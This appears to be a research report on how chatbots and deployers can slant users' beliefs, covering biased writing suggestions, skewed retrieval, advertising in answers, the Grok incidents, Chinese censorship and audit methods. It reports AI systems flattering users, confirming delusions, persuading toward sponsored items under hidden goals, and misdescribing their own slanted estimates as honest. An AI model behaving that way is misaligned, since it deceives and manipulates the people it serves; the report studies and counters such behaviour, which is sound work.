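The defence also doesn't justify concealment. Pradhan and colleagues argue that models should tell users when their own position is shaping the advice, and Claude's results show that a model can do this and still disagree. But a model's own account may be unreliable. In the giraffe test, Claude described its estimates as honest while adjusting them to suit the bet. A developer can compare thousands of answers and publish the slant it finds, which no model can do within a single reply.

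## Which other parts of the product can carry a slant?

Even if a developer trains a model to be even-handed and publishes test results showing that it is, another company could build a misleading product around it. The model only writes text, while other parts of the product determine which documents the model reads first, where its text appears, what appears beside it and what the user asks next.

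### Writing suggestions

Many email programs and word processors suggest an ending for a user's sentence, usually in grey text that the user can accept by pressing a key. A deployer can slant these suggestions with a hidden instruction, and the user sees only the suggested words, not the alternatives. For example, a customer reviewing a sleep supplement might type "The next morning, I" and see "woke up refreshed".

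In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues first tested whether slanted writing suggestions change opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3 that favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those who saw favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Critical suggestions moved opinion about as far in the other direction.

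*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). Some saw suggestions of about 24 words each, written by GPT-3.5 and favouring the tests. They ended up more supportive of testing than people who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

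In the second experiment, researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance so they could measure how far each person's opinion moved. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on two of these subjects and conservative on the other two. Participants who were shown suggestions moved towards them, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not shift. Because these are mostly questions of values, the experiments show that the suggestions influenced people's opinions, but not that they distorted people's beliefs.

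Few people noticed the slant. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the 2023 study, only 30% of people who disagreed with the slant spotted it, compared with 10% of those who agreed.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people before they wrote that the suggestions were biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group shifted less than people who received no warning.

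### Why writing a view may change it

To test whether the suggestions worked only by giving people new arguments, Williams-Ceci's team showed a third group in the first experiment a list of the AI's arguments before they began writing. The list shifted opinions less than the suggestions did, so the arguments don't explain the whole effect. The rest could come from the act of writing or from the timing of the suggestions, which appear repeatedly while someone is deciding what to say. The comparison doesn't separate the two.

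Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, because a mismatch feels uncomfortable. They may infer what they think from their own words. Or writing in favour of one side may make that side's arguments easier to remember. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions still differed from those of people who wrote alone. They may have put the suggested ideas into their own words, or reading the ideas may have been enough to influence them. However, participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who refused may have differed from the others to begin with.

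Jakesch and colleagues also found that the AI's suggestions affected the first sentence of people's posts about as much as the last. This suggests that the AI didn't convince people gradually, since their posts should then have grown more one-sided as they went on.

All of these experiments measured opinions soon after participants wrote, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or builds up with daily use. Tools that rewrite a whole message could have a similar influence. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measures the bias that models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, introduce when they improve or draft social media posts. That bias could reach the posts' readers as well as their writers.

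### The sources a model reads

When a chatbot searches the web or a database, a program called a retriever ranks documents by how well they match the question, and the model receives only the top few. Whoever controls the database or the ranking can therefore limit which documents reach the model, without changing the model. The user sees an answer, often with links, but not the documents that ranked too low.

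Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested how little it takes to tilt the answers. They added up to seven documents per topic to the database, all favouring the same side, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 210 contested questions on 42 topics. The model had to answer from the five highest-ranked documents. Two people checked 252 of the added documents, and the researchers ultimately judged that every one contained verifiable claims that its sources supported.

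At the highest setting, the added documents made up an average of 19% of the material for and against each topic. When they favoured a proposal, supporting answers led opposing ones by 37 percentage points. When they opposed it, opposing answers led by 33 points. Models from four other developers also shifted towards whichever side the added documents took. Since each answer drew on only five documents, a few that matched the question well could displace the rest.

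Instructing the model to weigh both sides equally reduced the lead from 37 points to only 26. Giving it two documents from each side and a neutral one reduced the lead to 15, and doing both reduced it to 2. An instruction works less well than better sources because it can't supply the evidence that the retriever left out. Equal numbers of documents are a crude remedy, though, since one side may deserve more weight.

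Yang's team didn't test how the answers affected readers, but older research on search engines provides evidence that ranking can affect people. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reviews experiments in which search results that favoured one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters. In one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who recognised the bias moved even further towards the favoured candidate on average. This doesn't show that noticing bias makes people more vulnerable, because those who noticed it may have read the results more closely than others did.

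The closest test with a chatbot is *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024). About 220 people used GPT-4 to research universal health care, sanctuary cities or student debt, and then wrote a short essay. For some, the system searched a balanced set of documents. For others, it searched only neutral documents and documents supporting one side, and the model had instructions to favor that side.

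When the slant matched what people already thought, their attitudes moved 0.27 points further in that direction on a six-point scale, while the attitudes of people who used the balanced system didn't change on average. That difference just missed statistical significance. A slant against people's views didn't change their minds, although their essays were much less one-sided than those of people whose system agreed with them. People noticed a slant against their view, but they rated a system slanted in their favour as hardly more biased than the balanced one.

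The experiment can't isolate the effect of the slanted sources, because the researchers slanted the instructions too. The people who used the balanced system had also been recruited for an earlier experiment, so participants were not assigned to systems entirely at random. Users' own questions are another source of bias. In the earlier experiment, people asked more questions that favoured their existing view when they used a chatbot than when they used an ordinary search engine. A retriever that looks for the closest match to a one-sided question may well return one-sided documents.

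A balanced list of sources doesn't necessarily correct a slanted answer. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) gave 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results on raw milk, fluoridated water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone saw the same mix of positive, negative and neutral results. Most also saw a slanted AI summary that contained only information from those results.

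People who read a summary about benefits were 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who read about harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift equals about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes further than one in the middle, so the layout mattered as well as the wording. Participants couldn't open the results as real users could, but they spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one.

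*Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five search products on 11,000 real queries and found that the AI systems cited very different sources. Biases in the choice of sources then grew as the AI wrote its answer. The study didn't test whether these differences affected users.

### Advertising woven into answers

A company can place an advertisement beside an answer or work it into the text. Working it into the text doesn't require a biased model. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, describes an add-on called PILA that leaves the original model unchanged and rewrites its finished answer to include sponsored content. The user sees only the rewritten version.

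*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found that a chatbot steered most shoppers to a sponsored book, and also measured whether the shoppers noticed. The 2,012 participants each chose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so a shopper who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

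The last column of the table shows how well people identified the sponsored books. The researchers asked anyone who had noticed bias which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the product promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
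| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot's descriptions of the books affected which ones people chose, while showing the sponsored books first made little difference. When the chatbot tried to persuade, it wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot described the alternatives flatly or added caveats about them. Outright false claims were rare, so a shopper would find little to fact-check.

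The labels made people better at spotting sponsored books, but the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was small enough that it could be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

The experiment measured participants' choices but not their beliefs. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and only about a third kept it, whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, so most of those who had kept their book still did. But choosing a book is largely a matter of taste, and the stakes are much lower than in choosing a medicine or a loan.

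*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Participants rated answers containing unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. About half of those whose chatbot labelled its advertisements noticed no advertising. After the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing, participants described it as manipulative.

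ChatGPT keeps its ads outside the answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that ads had launched in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan. They can appear on the Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive ones. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its answers. It also promises to label every ad as sponsored and separate it visually from the answer. Anthropic has chosen to keep advertising out of conversations with Claude, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*.

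If ChatGPT works as OpenAI describes, the 61.2% figure doesn't apply to its advertisements, because in that experiment the chatbot itself did the promoting. But even when advertisements are separate from answers, someone who reads a cautious answer about insomnia next to an advertisement for a sleep supplement might take the advertisement as a recommendation, and neither experiment tested that layout.

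### Suggested questions

Many assistants end an answer with a few questions that the user can click on. A deployer can slant the conversation by choosing which ones to offer. After an answer about a sleep supplement, the buttons might read "How quickly does it work?" and "When should I take it?", but never "Can I drive the next morning?" The model could answer every question the user clicks on accurately, and the user would still not learn that the supplement can cause grogginess the next morning, or see that the deployer had left that question out.

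Buttons that suggest the next question could influence users, who often build on the last answer. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024) examined what users of a business assistant asked next. About 30% of their questions expanded on the topic, and 11% followed up on the assistant's answer. The paper used these patterns to design helpful suggestions and did not test slanted ones.

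Evidence that suggested questions can change beliefs is thin. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) warns that the arrangement of options may reinforce what users already believe, but notes that researchers haven't fully explored this. Even audits of ordinary search engines, which have suggested queries for years, disagree about bias. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) examined searches for politicians and partly contradicts earlier findings that suggestions differ between groups.

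The closest experiment on people used videos. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein and Flores (2024) showed 1,463 American voters a simulated version of YouTube. Voters' opinions and preferences shifted when the order of the videos favoured one candidate, especially if the "up-next" suggestion did too. A suggested question could likewise lead a user from one favourable answer to another. The effect could be much weaker, though, because a video can persuade people by itself, while a question only leads to an answer that may not be slanted.

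### Stored memories

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has to choose what to keep. Suppose a user mentions dreading sleepless nights and, on another day, says they drive a lorry for work, starting at six in the morning. If the assistant stores only the first fact, even an impartial model will later recommend a sleep supplement without considering that the user drives early in the morning. Some products let users view and edit their stored memories, but the list doesn't show what the assistant discarded or which facts it used in a particular answer.

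Such a record can grow quickly. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred users' interests, personality and demographic details from at most half an hour of conversation, then used this profile to choose products and tailor the advertising. The experiment compared tailored advertising with no advertising, so its results can't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of advertising itself.

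Other evidence on memory is indirect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short user profile made models wrongly agree more often, but they didn't measure users' beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's opinions and found that personal data made political arguments only slightly more persuasive. Neither study tested a memory that leaves out the facts most likely to change the advice. A paired-prompt test could check for such gaps by comparing answers based on the stored memories with answers based on the user's full history.

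## Does any of this happen in everyday use?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers slanted an AI on purpose. Slanted chatbots have also reached the public, and in several cases outsiders have learned something about the cause. The table sorts five such cases by cause and intent. Nobody is known to have measured changes in users' beliefs in any of them.

| Case | Cause of the slant | Who was responsible | Was it meant? |
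|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | An instruction in the system prompt | Someone xAI did not name | Yes, by whoever wrote it, but xAI says it broke company policy |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | The model looked up its owner's opinions | No known instruction | No, according to xAI |
| Chinese models | Legal limits on political content | The Chinese government, through developers | The limits were, but perhaps not each false answer |
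| American models answering in Chinese | Probably the text they learned from | Nobody at the developers, as far as is known | Probably not |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training that rewarded users' approval | OpenAI | No, according to OpenAI |

### Grok and "white genocide"

For several hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. A baseball podcast, for example, had asked for a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said someone had edited Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to xAI, the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policies.

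Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes, and that the company promised extra checks on what employees could alter. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site.

This is the best-documented case of a deliberate slant in a major chatbot, because the company confirmed the instruction. It was also clumsy, because Grok raised the subject with people who hadn't asked about it, and they noticed at once. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it would have affected fewer people, but they would have had less reason to suspect anything.

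xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. Two months later it removed another directive from the prompt, after Grok had started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Someone who adds a political instruction therefore can't be sure what else it will change.

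### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users found that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a controversial question. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of the 64 sources it cited concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The computer scientist Simon Willison got a similar result on his first attempt. As Willison (2025) describes in *Grok*, he asked which side it supported, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict.

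Nobody has found an instruction telling Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI had changed the system prompt by 15 July. The company also said that it did not want a truth-seeking AI to behave like this and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

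If xAI's explanation is right, the slant was unintended and the company began to correct it within a week. But the explanation comes only from xAI. Musk has also tried to make Grok challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). Training towards that goal could have taught the model to treat Musk's opinions as a guide, even if nobody wanted it to search for them.

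Publishing the system prompt would not have exposed this behaviour, since the prompt contained no instruction for it. Users discovered it because Grok displayed its searches and some of its reasoning. If a model had learned the same opinions in training, it would not have needed to search, and its users would have seen only the answer.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

The case with the clearest intent is a Chinese law. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Developers must pass a security assessment before releasing a public service. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the compulsory registration, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

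In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

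A refusal at least tells users that something is missing. Some of the answers were worse. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models, although two of the Chinese models did no worse than OpenAI's. Pan and Xu describe three patterns:

- **Refutation.** Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that no official information in China identified him as one.
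- **Avoidance.** Asked about internet censorship, a model said that the government manages the internet lawfully, and left out the system that blocks foreign websites.
- **Fabrication.** Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a model called him a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

The last answer could be an ordinary error by a model whose training data contained little about Liu, perhaps because of censorship. Pan and Xu therefore checked whether training text alone could explain the gap between Chinese and American models. If it did, the language of the question should matter a great deal, since Chinese text is more heavily censored than English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the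 Chinese models were not simply less capable.

ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect. The rules may therefore have caused the refusals, but ChatGLM was also developed at a university, which might explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove cause. The intention to restrict answers is clear, though. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

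How much this affects beliefs probably depends on who is asking. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed users often ask such questions to test the system and learn little from the reply, while someone who wants basic facts may not realise that any are missing. Non-political questions can be affected too. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

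### Chinese censorship in American models

Censorship can also affect models whose developers never agreed to it. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A likely reason is that both models learned Chinese from text that the Chinese government had shaped. Something similar may happen in English. An earlier study cited by Aldahoul and colleagues found that a GPT model was less critical of China in Chinese and less critical of the United States in English.

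American models also often refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise democratic ones, according to the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026). This source is an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence for the details.

In these cases, the government wanted the slant but had no control over the models, and the companies in control had no obvious reason to want them slanted.

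### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

All of these cases came to light because somebody noticed something odd or went looking for it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined ordinary use instead. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read and rated the conversations.

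The researchers looked for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's view of reality, that the user would hand moral judgements over to the AI, and that the user would hand over personal decisions. They rated the first, "reality distortion potential", on a four-level scale.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information, corrects misunderstandings and admits uncertainty |
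| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor error pass |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief, fails to challenge a misperception or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information |

Severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues consider the second figure a minimum, because people who act on a false belief may never return to the chat to mention it. They estimate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential.

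The AI usually distorted reality by agreeing with users rather than inventing facts. In some conversations, it answered users' suspicions of surveillance or persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". The distortions were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Users typically sought the AI's validation and built on it, so the distortion tended to grow as the conversation went on.

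The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rates therefore understate the risk for someone asking about a sleep supplement.

In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the increase happened because the models changed or because different people were leaving ratings.

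The study is better at finding obvious distortion than subtle slant. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, so a slant it shared with the Claude models it was rating could pass as accurate information. It also saw only the conversations, so it would have had trouble spotting relevant facts that Claude had left out. Because the study covered Anthropic's own consumer product, it provides little evidence about what other deployers do with Claude.

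### Ordinary conversations and political opinions

Political slant seems milder than the Grok cases might suggest. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models political questions that real people had asked ChatGPT. Three other language models then rated the answers to 883 questions. Between 64% and 80% of each newer model's answers were rated neutral, and the rest leaned liberal more often than conservative. The three models' ratings often differed, so these figures are rough. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that a *Washington Post* test also found clear leanings in many chatbots, with ChatGPT most often presenting left-leaning arguments.

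Such leanings may have little effect on users. Pradhan and colleagues found that models steer their advice towards their own positions, but acknowledge that the effect of ordinary conversation can be too small to detect. They cite an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues in which 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, most after a three-minute chat with a model. For each topic, the researchers picked the models that leaned furthest to the left and right, which should have made any effect easier to find.

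Without instructions to take a side, the models had an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points, but a rough conversion of the published odds ratios suggests that the true effect could be as large as 1.4 points. The campaign advertising studies that Aldahoul and colleagues use for comparison found average effects on vote choice of 0.7 to 2.3 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out that an ordinary chat with a left- or right-leaning model has about as much effect as a political advert.

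Ordinary chatbots can also make beliefs more accurate. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people in the UK who used a chatbot came to believe more true information and less misinformation, to the same extent as people who searched the web.

### Do chatbots pull people towards the centre?

Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026) suggested that all the leading chatbots nudged people away from extreme political positions. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The pattern held even when the chatbots knew a user's politics. The starting opinions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

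However, as a critic explains in UnHerd (2026), language models simulated the users in this analysis, and Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of their first opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's. If a chatbot's answers score 45 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), a user who starts at 100 ends at 89, and a user who starts at 0 ends at 9. Under this formula, any chatbot that avoids the extremes will move users at both ends inwards, whether or not real people would respond that way.

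The 20% is also hard to justify. Burn-Murdoch cites a study by Hackenburg and colleagues for it, but the critic notes that this study tested chatbots instructed to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues' result suggests that a chatbot without such instructions should get a much smaller weight. The analysis does show that chatbots' answers are more moderate than the views of committed partisans.

A moderate opinion can be inaccurate. Another of Burn-Murdoch's findings is more relevant to distortion. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, which are over-represented on social media.

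### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. The false memories in the robbery experiment lasted at least a week. For most of the other experiments, nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of a single conversation to fade within days or weeks, as the effects of campaign adverts typically do. But people return to the same assistant, which could renew the effect before it has gone. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the total shift remains after each month. The total would level off at about 17 points with one conversation a month (10 ÷ 0.6), and at about 49 with one a week, because about 80% would remain after each week.

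The second figure is surely too high, because people hear the same arguments again and those who already agree can't be persuaded much further. The eight-week experiment on covert political persuasion found little effect.

### Small effects or large ones?

One reason to expect small effects outside the laboratory is that researchers pay participants for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with an AI. However, their participants could have stopped after two messages without losing any pay, and on average they continued for seven.

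Many everyday users read one answer and leave, which would weaken the effect but not remove it. In the same study, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, so the message alone had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Users also have other sources. Someone wondering about a supplement can read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist, and anyone who finds an assistant biased can switch to another. These options limit the effect of obvious slants, such as Grok's remarks about South Africa, more than that of subtle ones. In most of the experiments where participants were asked about the bias, few had noticed it.

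Those who expect larger effects cite users' trust. Participants in Aldahoul and colleagues' study thought they were having an informational chat, which the researchers suggest may leave people less on guard than open persuasion. Some users are also more vulnerable than the average participant. In Anthropic's sample, about 1 conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and distorted beliefs were more common in those conversations.

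The number of people using the same system also matters. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. When people consult thousands of different advisers, the advisers' biases partly cancel out, but a slant in one chatbot pushes all its users the same way. Pradhan and colleagues argue, though they did not test this on people, that someone who keeps consulting the same assistant is nudged towards its positions "question by question", and that opinion could become more uniform as a result.

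The best evidence for small effects comes from models that nobody had told to persuade. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, a short instruction raised the effect from undetectable to more than 10 points. The effects of today's chatbots may therefore be small mainly because deployers haven't told them to persuade, and a deployer can change that by editing a system prompt.

### An example of scale

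Even a small effect could change many decisions. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users has a slant in favour of a sleep supplement, and make four further assumptions:

1. In a given month, 1% of users ask about the supplement, which is 10 million people.
2. Before they ask, their belief that it is safe is spread evenly from 0 to 100.
3. Anyone above 60 buys it, so 4 million of them would have done so anyway.
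4. The slanted answer raises each person's belief by 2 points, a fifth of a 10-point shift in an experiment.

Everyone who started between 58 and 60 now buys, which adds 200,000 buyers, or 2% of those who asked. A 10-point shift would add a million, and there would be no extra buyers if ordinary users ignored the slant. The total is only as reliable as the assumed shift, which is the number researchers know least about for everyday use.

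Such an effect would also be hard to detect. It would raise the share of people who buy from 40% to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need about 9,500 people in each of two groups, far more than most of the studies described here had. A company that runs the chatbot could do this test on its own users in a day, while outside researchers would have to recruit and pay 19,000 people.

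## How can distortion be detected and reduced?

Some remedies work fairly well once someone knows that a chatbot is slanted. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its false claims about conspiracy theories, and immediate corrections undid most of the false belief. But a company that slants its chatbot on purpose has no reason to use either remedy, so a user, an outside tester or someone who can examine the model's internals would have to notice the slant first.

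### Labels that appear during a conversation

Users see only their own conversation, so they need help to recognise manipulation in it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested labels that point out manipulation as it happens. In the experiment, 488 people in the US each asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic and sent it seven to ten messages. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden goal. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

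About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a notice after the third reply stating that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, every reply that used a manipulative tactic, including earlier ones, had a small tag under it that named the type of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them and what hidden incentive it might serve.

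People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without labels and 3.3 points with them. The labels therefore reduced the shift by 12 points (plausible range about 8 to 16), or 78%.

Participants chose from topics they had given some of their lowest initial ratings, so some of the change in both groups may have been low ratings returning to their usual level. The 78% figure is therefore less certain than the 12-point gap.

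People who saw labels also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less. Their willingness to act on the advice fell by less than their opinion of the chatbot did. They rarely confronted the chatbot. In 40.5% of their messages they just continued the conversation, and they challenged the substance of the advice about six times as often as the chatbot's motives.

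### Why these labels may work better than warnings

General warnings did little to protect people from slanted writing suggestions or from a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel. Users who are warned that an AI "may be biased" still don't know which sentences to discount, or by how much. The labels, by contrast, pointed to a specific phrase and motive while people were still making up their minds. Smith and colleagues suggest that when people recognise an attempt at influence, they can reinterpret it as a tactic rather than neutral advice.

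The kind of influence may matter too. Flattery and false urgency are easy to recognise once someone points them out, but a good argument for one side still looks like a good argument even when it is labelled. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because no group received only a general warning or only a statement of the chatbot's hidden goal, either of which might have had much of the same effect.

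The bigger obstacle is producing the labels. In the experiment, the chatbot planned each tactic before it wrote a reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. A real product would need a program to recognise manipulation from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tried this with a language model and gave up. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with two researchers was only 0.01 to 0.11, and the researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49.

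A deployer could supply accurate labels for its own chatbot, but one that wanted to mislead users would not. Labels attached to phrases also can't mark a fact the chatbot left out. A user can sometimes find omitted facts by asking for the case against a recommendation or consulting another source, but can't tell whether the chatbot would have answered someone else differently.

### What outside testers can find

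Outside testers can use paired-prompt tests, changing who asks a question or how they ask it. Developers run similar tests. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five versions each, with different political slants, and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic asks its models to argue opposing positions and compares the results.

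Asking a model for both sides of an issue can reveal differences in tone as well as refusals. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. On average, every model hedged more when presenting the case against a position than the case for it, and the average across models showed the same pattern in every language. A tester who checked only whether the models had written both arguments would have missed this difference.

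Pradhan and colleagues found that a model can argue both sides equally well and still give slanted advice. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen preferred REST to GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. It wrote an excellent argument for GraphQL when a user who leaned that way requested one, but argued for REST when the user asked for help deciding. Pradhan and colleagues point out that a model can pass the usual test, which checks whether it argues both sides equally well, either because it has set its own position aside or because it has none. To find slanted advice, a tester has to ask for advice twice, as users who lean in opposite directions.

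Timoneda varied the user as well. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question about one of five topics, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The systems treated users very differently on abortion:

- OpenAI's GPT shifted towards the views of every type of user.
- Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone.
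- Anthropic's Claude gave a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else, although it did not adopt the conservatives' views.
- xAI's Grok moved towards conservative users but gave liberal users centrist answers.

Timoneda found Claude's pattern only by counting refusals as a result. A tester who scored only the answers would have missed that Claude was much more likely to answer some users than others. Refusal rates can also vary with the language of the question. In an earlier audit that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90% of Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin but only 19% of English ones.

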